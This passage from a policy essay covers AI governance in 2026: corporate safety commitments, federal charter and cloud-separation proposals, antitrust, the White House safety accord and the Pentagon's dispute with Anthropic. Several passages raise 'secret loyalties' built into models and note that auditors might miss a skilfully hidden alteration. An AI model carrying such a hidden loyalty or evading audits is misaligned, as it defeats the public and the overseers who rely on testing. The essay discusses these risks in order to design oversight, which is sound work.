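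This argument fits OpenAI's history well, but Anthropic's less so. The founders' share now makes a hostile takeover of Anthropic almost impossible, and no investor is known to have demanded the end of the pause commitment; the pressure came from competition. Anthropic's leaders could sincerely believe they were serving the mission and still end up acting as a company interested only in profit would. Such drift is hard to detect from inside because each step has a respectable reason.

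The best defence of the company is that its 2023 promise reflected what people knew at the time. Anthropic called the trust an experiment from the start and wrote that it is "rare to get something like this right on the first try". A rule that nobody can revise may become useless or harmful. If a pause by one company really would let developers with weaker safeguards take the lead, keeping the promise for the sake of consistency would be a mistake.

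This defence is reasonable, but it does not fully justify Anthropic's position. New evidence about a test can justify a better test, but every developer could use the argument about rivals to excuse almost any retreat for as long as the race continued. That argument also supports legislation. If a company is willing to pause but not to do so alone, a law that binds its rivals removes its excuse for continuing. Anthropic appears to agree in principle, since one of the five aims in its report is to make safety a universal practice "backstopped by law".

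### Making internal safeguards compulsory

Some scholars would keep the safeguards inside the company but stop it from abandoning them. Fan and Nguyen studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and want to require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. They think the unusual structures that such companies invented for themselves are full of conflicts of interest. A standard committee would be easier for courts and investors to understand than a structure with five classes of stock.

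The proposal would have changed little at Anthropic in February. The company's board now has a committee that helps oversee model safety and security, and the proposal would not require the board to follow the committee's advice. A stronger version would forbid the board to weaken a published safety commitment without the committee's consent, and would bar executives from choosing the committee's members. Congress would also have to define carefully which companies the law covers, because a law for "startups" might not apply to a company worth more than $1 trillion.

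In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) argues that board oversight is not enough, because directors know only what the staff tell them. At OpenAI in 2024, the chief executive appointed the group that decided which dangers to report to the board. Caputo proposes giving a developer's safety staff protection similar to that at bodies such as the Federal Reserve, where governors serve 14-year terms and the president can dismiss them only for cause. The safety staff would report directly to the board, which would approve their appointments, and a separate fund would pay them so that their jobs did not depend on the company's growth.

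Caputo's protections would help most where Anthropic's policy is weakest. The Responsible Scaling Officer shares the final decision on risk with the chief executive, and an officer who fears for their job will find it hard to disagree. With the protections, the officer could have opposed the February change and told the trustees why. The board could still have overruled the objection, but it could not have claimed that everyone responsible for safety agreed. Caputo accepts that such offices would slow decisions, and he thinks companies would still need outside regulation. The protections would be much more reliable in a statute, because a company that creates an independent office can also abolish it.

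Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, puts more weight on the law outside the company. After an outbreak of food poisoning from ice cream killed three people, his 2019 ruling let a shareholder sue the manufacturer's directors because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. The ruling already gives AI companies' directors good reason to monitor their most serious risks. But it concerns whether a board monitors risks, so Anthropic's board could monitor a risk closely and still decide to take it.

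In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025), Strine points to tobacco, asbestos and opioids as evidence that companies will not restrain themselves when harm is profitable. He compares the market to a badly refereed football match, in which even the cleanest players begin to foul to survive. Anthropic gave much the same explanation for its February decision. Strine proposes strict liability, at least at first. A company whose AI harmed someone would have to pay even if the victim could not prove carelessness, and could not defend itself by saying it did not understand how its system worked.

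Strict liability would have changed Anthropic's calculation more than a new committee would have. A board may accept the argument that rivals create the same danger, but it would be no defence against a victim's claim. Anthropic and its rivals would therefore have a financial reason to delay risky models. Liability is much less useful against a seizure of power, because courts award damages only after the harm.

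A legislature could combine these ideas in a fairly simple rule. A large developer that wanted to weaken a published safety commitment would have to notify a regulator and wait 90 days. During that time, its safety officer, protected from dismissal, would publish an opinion, and directors whom the founders could not remove would vote on the change. Under this rule, Anthropic might still have dropped its promise in February, but critics could have answered its reasons before the decision was final, and the trustees would have had to say publicly whether they supported it.

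## Proposals to charter AI companies and separate them from cloud providers

Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic. They also rent it computing power, and each sells AI models that compete with Anthropic's. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat whose Seattle district includes Amazon's headquarters, wants to forbid this combination of roles. Her proposed National AI Charter Act would require every AI company to hold a federal charter and bar any company from owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems.

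Rep. Jayapal released the plan on 1 October 2026 and defended it at a conference on 1 December. It is still an outline of what a bill would contain. *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), from her office, describes a mix of bank regulation, with its constant supervision and ownership limits, and the federal testing required for nuclear materials and dangerous weapons. Unlike the July FRONTIER Act, the charter law would leave state laws in force.

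### What a charter would demand

A company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller companies, oversee compliance and manage federal testing, and charter fees would pay for it. Companies would need reapproval every ten years. Among other things, a chartered company would have to:

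- pass tests in isolated government facilities and obtain federal approval before releasing a high-risk system;
- maintain an emergency shutdown mechanism that federal inspectors could trigger by direct order;
- have its executives certify safety and compliance every quarter, under penalty of perjury;
- give board seats to a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate;
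- employ an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board;
- recognise union representation and bargain with its workers.

Much of the framework deals with other harms, such as the unauthorised use of artists' work and chatbots that encourage eating disorders. A "Monopoly Data Tax" on large technology companies would fund payments to all Americans.

Several of the terms would constrain a company's own leaders. If the quarterly certificate covered secret loyalties, a chief executive who was hiding one would have to commit perjury every quarter. The union requirement could give some protection to an engineer who refused to build a secret loyalty into a model, even where no whistleblower law applied, because most American union contracts forbid dismissal without just cause.

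The framework would probably also cover Alder, the hypothetical developer that spends $3 billion and sells almost nothing, because the test for congressional approval is a company's value. But the framework does not define "AI company". A bank that trains its own fraud-detection model might count as one, which would be a serious problem for the bank because a chartered AI company could not own a banking business.

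### Congress as the gatekeeper

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bureau of the Treasury, charters national banks under general rules, so Congress does not approve each one. Congress did once grant individual charters. The best-known was the 20-year charter it gave the Second Bank of the United States in 1816. President Andrew Jackson, who regarded the bank as a political enemy, vetoed the charter's renewal in 1832. In the same century, American states moved from chartering companies by individual acts to general incorporation laws, partly because the old system encouraged bribery and favouritism.

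Jayapal's framework would bring back this problem for the largest AI companies. If Congress approved each charter by passing an act, the president could veto it. A president who wanted a developer to train politically loyal systems could then pressure the company by threatening to veto its charter.

Congress would also face a heavy workload. The research firm CB Insights counted 498 private AI companies worth at least $1 billion worldwide in 2025. If 200 companies needed congressional approval, Congress would have to decide an average of 20 renewals a year. In 2026, it struggled to bring any AI bill to the House floor. It would be better for the new authority to charter companies of every size under rules written by Congress.

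Jayapal's office says that companies that break the terms of their charter would "get shut down". In her Capitol Forum article, *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Jayapal adds that executives could face criminal consequences for reckless or repeated offences. The article does not specify who would revoke a charter or describe any appeal. Under banking law, the Comptroller can quickly put a failing bank into receivership, but a bank forfeits its charter for its directors' deliberate violations only if a federal court finds that they occurred. An AI law could likewise let the authority suspend a dangerous system at once and leave permanent revocation of the charter to a judge.

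Charters might also protect the companies that already hold them from new competitors. Two Federal Reserve economists, Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, found that Americans founded more than 100 banks a year between 1990 and 2008, but only seven in total between 2009 and 2013. They attributed at least three-quarters of the fall to low interest rates and weak demand, so stricter regulation was probably a minor cause. Still, the cost of a charter would burden a small AI company more than it would burden Google.

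The Heritage Foundation's *A Federalist Approach to AI Policy* proposes a much looser version, in which Congress would authorise both the federal government and the states to issue optional charters to AI companies. An optional charter could not restrain a company that declined it, so it would do little to prevent a power grab.

### What companies would have to sell

At the December conference, someone asked Jayapal whether Amazon Web Services would have to choose between its cloud infrastructure and its AI systems and sell one. She said it would, Saxena reports. Other large technology companies would face similar choices:

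| Company | AI infrastructure | AI systems | Other business barred to a chartered AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Cloud computing and its own chips | Nova models | Retail |
| Google | Cloud computing and its own chips | Gemini models | Search |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing | Copilot and its own models | Search and social media |
| Meta | Data centres for its own use | Its own models and assistant | Social media |

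How much each company would have to sell depends on definitions that the framework leaves out. If only companies with AI systems needed a charter, Amazon could give up its models and keep its cloud and retail businesses. If cloud providers needed one too, Amazon would also have to separate those two businesses.

The framework would ban cross-equity stakes, so Amazon and Google would presumably have to sell their shares in Anthropic. At a valuation of $1 trillion, those shares would be worth about $280 billion. The framework would also affect OpenAI and Anthropic, because both announced plans in 2025 for their own data centres.

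Rep. Jayapal has pursued this idea for years. *Jayapal and Lawmakers Release Anti-Monopoly Agenda for “A Stronger Online Economy”* (2021), from her office, announced five bipartisan bills after a 16-month House investigation. One, her Ending Platform Monopolies Act, would have stopped dominant online platforms from owning businesses that gave them a conflict of interest. It passed the House Judiciary Committee but never became law.

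Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would instead let one company own data centres, chips, models and advanced robotics, but nothing else. The bill covers companies with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would have to make them split off their other businesses within 90 days.

Under Sanders's bill, Google would have to split its AI business from its search engine, but the new AI company could still train models on its own chips. The bill would stop a company from using profits or customers in another market to dominate AI. It would not help a developer that rents computers from a competitor, which is the problem Jayapal wants to solve.

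### Why cloud companies have power over developers

Training a leading model costs a great deal, but serving one more customer costs very little. A company that spends $1 billion on training has to recover $100 from each customer if it has ten million, but only $10 if it has 100 million. A rival with an equally good model and fewer customers must charge more or lose money. Vipra and Korinek (2023) conclude in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable models therefore tends towards natural monopoly, where one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several can.

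Other factors also favor concentration. One company can make several models for different uses more cheaply than several companies can, and newcomers struggle to find enough data, computing power and skilled staff. Vipra and Korinek expected one or a few producers to lead, with much stronger competition among models behind the frontier. So far, a few producers have led.

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, divides the AI supply chain into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. When someone used ChatGPT in 2024, for example, the application drew on OpenAI's GPT-4 model, which ran in Microsoft's cloud on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC made. Narechania and Sitaraman worry most about a company that extends its power up or down this chain. A company that controls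 one layer can favour its own products in the next, copy its customers' ideas or make it expensive for them to leave.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated that in the third quarter of 2025 Amazon had 29% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%.

Cloud providers also finance the developers that rent from them. In October 2025 Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI, which promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A month later Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. The FTC's staff reported in January 2025 that such partnerships could give the cloud provider rights to be consulted, a share of revenue and access to sensitive technical information.

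But developers are no longer tied to a single supplier. OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon in November 2025, and Anthropic rents from all three large cloud companies. A developer that can move its work has some protection against a supplier that treats it badly, though it would have no obvious alternative if all three did.

Narechania and Sitaraman want legislators to set rules in advance instead of leaving the problem to antitrust lawsuits. They reject the objection that AI changes too fast to regulate, because the models change quickly but the layers of the industry do not. Delay also gives the leading companies time to entrench themselves. The argument is convincing for rules about access to cloud computing, but less so for a permanent ban on companies operating in two layers, because nobody knows whether developers will still depend on today's cloud companies in ten years.

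### How the separation of banks worked and wore away

The Glass-Steagall provisions of the Banking Act of 1933 separated commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, from investment banks, which help companies sell shares and bonds. Banks had a year to choose between the two businesses. J.P. Morgan chose commercial banking, and in 1935 several of its partners left to found the investment bank Morgan Stanley.

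Randall Kroszner and Raghuram Rajan (1994) found that securities sold before the law by commercial banks' affiliates had defaulted less often than similar ones sold by independent investment banks. This did not support legislators' belief that banks had sold the public bad securities to get rid of their own bad loans. The separation protected investment banks from competition. Amar Gande, Manju Puri and Anthony Saunders (1999) found that the fees companies paid to issue bonds fell when commercial banks returned to the business.

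The Federal Reserve weakened the law long before its repeal. The law barred banks from affiliating with a company "engaged principally" in securities, and in 1987 the Fed decided that this allowed an affiliate to earn up to 5% of its revenue from otherwise forbidden business. The Fed raised the limit to 10% in 1989 and 25% in 1996. In 1998 the bank Citicorp merged with Travelers, an insurer that owned an investment bank, and Congress repealed the main restrictions on affiliation the next year.

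Some critics blame the repeal for the 2008 financial crisis. The evidence is mixed, because Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns had remained mainly investment banks, and the old law would not have stopped their risky bets.

An AI law would face the same pressure for exceptions. A cloud company would reasonably want to use AI to run its data centres, and a model developer would want some computers of its own for its most secret work. A future regulator could then expand each exception. Legislators could write the limits on these exceptions into the statute as fixed numbers, so that only Congress could raise them.

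### What the AT&T break-up achieved

The closest precedent for separating cloud companies from developers is the break-up of AT&T, which owned most local telephone networks in the United States, the largest long-distance service and the main equipment maker. Rival long-distance companies such as MCI could reach customers only through AT&T's local lines. The Justice Department sued in 1974, and AT&T settled in January 1982.

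On 1 January 1984, AT&T transferred its local networks to seven new regional companies and kept its long-distance and equipment businesses. The regional companies had to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their lines and could not sell most long-distance service.

AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to less than half by the late 1990s, and prices fell sharply. Customers saved less than the fall in prices suggests, because regulators moved some costs from long-distance calls to monthly local bills. Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer found that American innovation in telecommunications increased after the break-up, driven by companies outside the old Bell System.

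A federal judge supervised the settlement for 12 years. In 1996 Congress replaced it with a law that let the regional companies sell long-distance service once they had opened their local markets. The companies had also begun to merge with one another, and in 2005 one of them, SBC, bought AT&T and took its name.

The separation therefore lasted about as long as it needed to create real competition in long-distance calls, so it is a better model than Glass-Steagall. It worked because the equal-access rule prevented the new local monopolies from favouring some long-distance companies over others. Jayapal's split would need a similar rule, because three cloud companies without models of their own could still favour the developer that paid them most.

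The comparison also shows a weakness in the case for separation. MCI had no other way to reach a customer's telephone, but an AI developer can rent computing power from several cloud providers. The tightest bottleneck in AI is probably the supply of advanced chips, a market Nvidia leads by a wide margin. Jayapal's plan would stop Nvidia from owning AI systems, but it would not give developers another chip supplier.

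AT&T also needed almost two years to carry out its separation after it had agreed to one. Sanders's deadline of 90 days looks impossible.

### Tools short of a break-up

Several rules could reduce the cloud companies' power without forcing companies to sell assets, and regulators have already applied some of these rules to AI.

A non-discrimination rule makes a company serve its rivals on the same terms as its own businesses. In December 2025 the European Commission opened a competition case over Meta's exclusion of other companies' AI chatbots from WhatsApp while its own remained. The same month, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the exclusion. In the United States, the July 2026 framework from Sen. Warner's office (2026) includes a proposed act on access and non-discrimination for AI agents. Such a rule could stop a shopping site from blocking a customer's AI agent while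 admitting its own.

Interoperability rules make products work together or make switching between them easier. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers move to a competitor and, from January 2027, bans charges for switching. This helps developers because moving large amounts of data out of a cloud can be expensive.

Merger control has done less. Britain's competition authority examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the investments by Amazon and Google in Anthropic, and decided that none qualified as a merger it could investigate in depth. In its case over Google's monopoly in search, the US Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell its AI investments, then dropped the request in March 2025 because it might unintentionally harm the AI market. The court later barred Google from exclusive contracts to distribute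 its Gemini assistant, but did not break up the company.

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) combines several of these tools. It imposes ongoing duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that many businesses rely on to reach their customers. The European Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and can order one that systematically breaks the rules to sell part of its business.

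The EU's Digital Markets Act covers cloud computing and virtual assistants but does not list AI models as a separate category. In November 2025 the European Commission began to investigate whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers, and aimed to finish within about a year. In January 2026 it opened proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI services the same access to Android features as Gemini has. The Commission would also decide whether chatbot providers could obtain some of Google's search data.

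These tools address most of the harm that separation is meant to prevent, and a regulator can adjust them if the market changes. But they leave the company with a reason to cheat. A cloud provider can give a rival's work low priority in ways that are hard to detect from outside, whereas one that sells no models has little to gain from doing so. It would be sensible to impose a non-discrimination rule first and let the regulator order separation if a company repeatedly breaks it. Jayapal's framework would also allow separation orders against companies that use their dominance to suppress competitors, but it would impose the main split on everyone from the start.

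### What separation would do to costs, racing and insiders

Separation would give new developers limited help. It would remove one reason for cloud companies to mistreat them, but training would still cost billions of dollars. Separation would also stop cloud companies from investing in them, and few other investors can supply as much money.

Separation would probably raise some costs. Google designs its chips and models together, and two separate companies would have to negotiate each change. Each might also add its own profit margin. If computing costs $100 and a single company adds 20%, the customer pays $120. If a cloud company adds 20% and a separate developer adds another 20%, the customer pays $144. Strong competition would shrink those margins, but the policy is proposed because competition is weak.

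Separation could improve or worsen safety. Vipra and Korinek point out that competing developers may release products sooner and spend less on safety research, while a dominant developer has more reason to prevent accidents because it would bear the losses itself. But a single flaw in a dominant model could affect everyone who relies on it. Separation might speed up the race if it brought in more developers, but it might also leave fewer, since the model businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft would lose access to their parent companies' profits and some might close or merge.

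Separating AI companies from cloud providers, like splitting a developer in two, would barely affect insiders' control of the models. The framework's certificates, safety officer and government tests address that problem much more directly than its ownership rules do.

The one exception is that a separate cloud company's records could expose a secret training run, whereas at an integrated company the same chief executive controls both the model and the records. This advantage would depend on a legal duty to report, because a cloud company has little reason to inform on a customer that pays it billions.

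The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 shows that a structural law can restrict the power of insiders. In the early 1930s, a few financiers controlled most of America's private electricity supply through pyramids of companies, with little of their own money at stake. The act required the Securities and Exchange Commission to simplify these groups and ensure they did not "unfairly or inequitably distribute voting power" among shareholders. The number of registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958. Congress repealed the act in 2005.

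A similar rule for AI might have prevented Anthropic's founders from keeping control through their special share. It would also have given more influence to investors who want faster growth, so it would need to protect directors who choose caution. Even so, limiting voting power addresses concentrated control inside a developer better than separating cloud providers from model developers does.

### Antitrust law and cooperation on safety

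More competition can make it harder for companies to cooperate on safety. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, arguing that one company should not stop alone. But if the leading developers agreed to delay their next models, they would risk breaking the Sherman Act, the 1890 law against agreements that restrain trade.

AI companies that agree to limit competition for the sake of safety might still break antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The engineers said that low bids led to unsafe buildings, but the court held that they could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. Sharing test methods or warnings about dangerous behaviour carries much less legal risk, because it does not usually limit what anyone sells.

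Supporters of an exemption say that legal uncertainty discourages useful cooperation, and that no company will pause unless it knows its rivals will too. Opponents fear a cartel, which technical cooperation can hide. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond what the law required. AI developers could likewise agree on a weak safety standard, or on a pause that kept newcomers from catching up.

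The 2026 dispute over Sanders's bill raises the same problem. The bill would give a public fund 50% of the shares in every large AI company. A seven-member commission would vote those shares and place representatives on the boards, with instructions to promote public safety and fair competition. The bill forbids the commission from voting its shares in ways that coordinate the conduct of competing companies.

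The American Action Forum, a centre-right research group, objects that representatives with a common agenda would vote the same way at every company. It compares this to one person serving as a director or officer of competing companies, which the Clayton Act prohibits. The objection is fair, but the bill's own ban might prevent the commission from voting to delay a dangerous kind of model at more than one developer, even if it thought they should all delay.

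A narrow antitrust exemption could address most of these concerns. It would cover agreements on safety testing, incident reports and temporary pauses, but not on prices, wages or customers. A public official would have to approve and publish each agreement, competitors could challenge it in court, and it would lapse after a few months. The Defense Production Act already protects some government-sponsored agreements between companies from antitrust claims, and federal officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies.

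If a statute ordered every developer to pause, the companies would need no exemption, because they would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement with each other. A statutory order is the cleaner solution for anything as serious as a pause, while an exemption is more useful for everyday exchanges of information, which Congress cannot direct in detail.

### One project instead of several

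Some people want to replace the competing companies with a single national effort. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches or surpasses people at every cognitive task. The government would have given money and long-term contracts to leading AI, cloud and data centre companies.

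A single project would end the race between American developers, and one set of guards could protect its models. Supporters also hope it would keep the United States ahead of China and leave more time for safety work. But other countries might respond by racing harder. The project would also remove the domestic rivals whose models could act as a check on its own.

Congress has created a company of this kind before. The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 set up Comsat, a private corporation with a public mission, to build a satellite network with other countries. Telephone companies and public shareholders each elected six of its directors, and the president appointed three with the Senate's consent, so no group had a majority. Comsat helped build a working global network within a few years, but a communications business could not have helped its managers overpower the government that chartered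 it.

Public ownership could also bring separate companies under one authority. According to the Miami Herald, President Donald Trump said he would meet AI companies to discuss federal stakes, in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner". Sanders's bill would go beyond passive investment by giving the government half the votes at every large developer. Its literal wording would also give the government half of every special class of shares, including those that Anthropic's founders and its trust use to choose directors.

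Sanders's bill is meant to keep this power away from the White House. No more than four of the seven commissioners could belong to one party, congressional leaders would draw up the lists of candidates, and the president could dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But the Supreme Court has narrowed such protections against dismissal in recent years. If a future court struck down this protection, a president could replace the commissioners and gain great influence over every leading developer.

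If a government wanted a single AI project, the law creating it would need to establish competition within the project. The law could require two teams to train models separately and test each other's models for secret loyalties, and could put different people in charge of the computers and the models. Congress, the courts and the executive would each need their own technical staff with direct access to the project. These rules would be hard to write and harder to maintain during a crisis, so several regulated companies still look safer than one project.

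## Oversight by the US executive through voluntary accords and procurement

A president can influence AI companies without owning shares in them or waiting for Congress. The federal government buys their models, clears their staff for secret work and can exclude them from its contracts. In 2026 the Trump administration used this influence to persuade six companies to accept outside safety auditors. It also excluded one of the six, Anthropic, from defence work after the company refused to lift two limits on military use of its model.

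### What six companies promised the White House

President Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). The other five companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which both sell AI models, did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the signatories promised internal controls, audits and board supervision. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

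The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed on five, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Due by | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
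| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap, with dates, for its technical controls on safety |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance |

The Accord's main advantage is speed. Illinois will not require an outside audit until 2028, and Congress has not passed any of its bills, so even a modest audit in 2027 would come sooner than any the law requires.

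But a company could keep all these promises and achieve very little. The hypothetical developer Cedar could hire an auditor on 30 December, give it a narrow task and never agree on a date for the report, because the schedule sets no deadline for auditors to finish. Cedar would also write its own standards, and a committee of its own board would review whether it had met them.

The president entirely controls the government's side of the arrangement. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. One of his deputies there is Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official who earlier wrote the memorandum justifying the exclusion of Anthropic. The published schedule does not give the task force the power to reject a weak standard or an unsuitable auditor, so its influence depends on what else the administration can offer or threaten.

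*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a company faces no penalty under the Accord for missing a deadline. Other laws might apply in an extreme case. A company that publicly promised an audit and never commissioned one could be misleading its customers or investors, and California's suit against OpenAI relies partly on that kind of claim. A promise to "aim" to hold a meeting would be much weaker grounds for such a claim. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the Accord binding, but it would need statutory authority to do so.

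Much of the process may also stay secret. Only the roadmap, one of the five commitments, involves an announcement, so the public may never learn what the auditors find. Under an executive order of 2 June, the administration also set up a separate voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models and kept its text confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish the text and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to AI systems. Early access helps find dangerous capabilities before release, but it also gives a few officials a head start with the strongest models. If the terms are secret, outsiders cannot check what those officials do with the models.

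### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, among other uses, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

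That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to conduct lethal warfare on its own, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered Pentagon officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

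The dispute came to a head in the last week of February:

- **24 February.** Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.
- **26 February.** Amodei refused in a public statement, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.
- **27 February.** Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence.
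- **4 March.** Anthropic received formal notice of the designation. That morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Hegseth's two threats were hard to reconcile, because one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that Claude was essential to it. The Pentagon also planned to keep using Claude for up to six months.

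The Department of War designated Anthropic under two laws, and legal challenges to each go to a different court, so Anthropic sued twice on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the measures before her within 17 days, but the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference with military technology during an active conflict.

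### Why the two courts disagreed

Both courts have since given full rulings, and they point in opposite directions.

| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or manipulate a product |
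| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No |
| Did Anthropic get a fair process? | No, because it had no chance to respond first | Yes, because it got prompt notice and could contest the decision afterwards |
| Outcome | The orders and the designation are unlawful | The designation stands |

The different statutes explain part of the conflict. After losing in California, the government itself told the appeals court that the two designations were distinct actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

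In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and that these refusals had blocked government users more than once. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also recently disagreed over whether their contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably doubt that Claude would do what it needed.

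This reading covers too many companies. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If that counts as manipulating a product, the Pentagon could declare almost any of them a supply-chain risk after a disagreement. The trade association CCIA complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what they may do. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points even though Congress's own words described different threats.

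The courts disagreed about free speech although both considered the same events, so the statutes do not explain the disagreement. In a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it. Because the Pentagon acted only when the negotiations failed, he concluded that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of the contract term. Lin emphasised that the punishment came one day after Amodei's public statement, and that Michael's memorandum cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for distrust.

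The scope of the punishment is better evidence of the motive than its timing, which fits both views because Amodei's statement was both the final refusal and a public criticism. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else, but Hegseth tried to stop thousands of other companies from dealing with Anthropic at all. That is hard to explain as a contract dispute and supports Lin's view. Katsas's view is more plausible for the measure before his court, which only removed Claude from the Pentagon's own supply chain.

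Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington, concluding that the 2018 law did not authorise the Pentagon's action. She therefore did not need to decide whether the action also violated the Constitution. At the hearing in May she had called it "spectacular overreach", as Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that he did not give the advance notice that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because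 it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

### The case for the government

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and wrote that the president and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". This is a serious argument for anyone worried about concentrated power, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei. A company that could switch off an army's systems during a war would hold power that nobody can check.

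Michael, of the Pentagon, stated that Anthropic had once offered to make exceptions to its limits if officials called the company in real time to ask for them. No commander would want to wait for a company's permission during an attack. The government also feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance to reflect its own moral views. Such a change would be close to a secret loyalty, and the auditing experiments suggest that the Pentagon's testers might well miss one that was skilfully hidden.

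The record in California weakens the argument against Anthropic in particular. The two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and it could not change a model or shut it down after delivery. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the danger of a hidden alteration is a reason to test every supplier's models thoroughly rather than to single out a company that openly states what it will not do.

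A country still should not depend on the conscience of a company's chief executive to keep its government from spying on its citizens, since the next chief executive might judge differently. But a standard of "all lawful uses" protects the public only as well as the law does. If Amodei was right that surveillance law has gaps, Congress should close them. Until it does, removing the company's limits leaves no restriction on the surveillance those gaps allow.

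### How the same powers can add or remove limits

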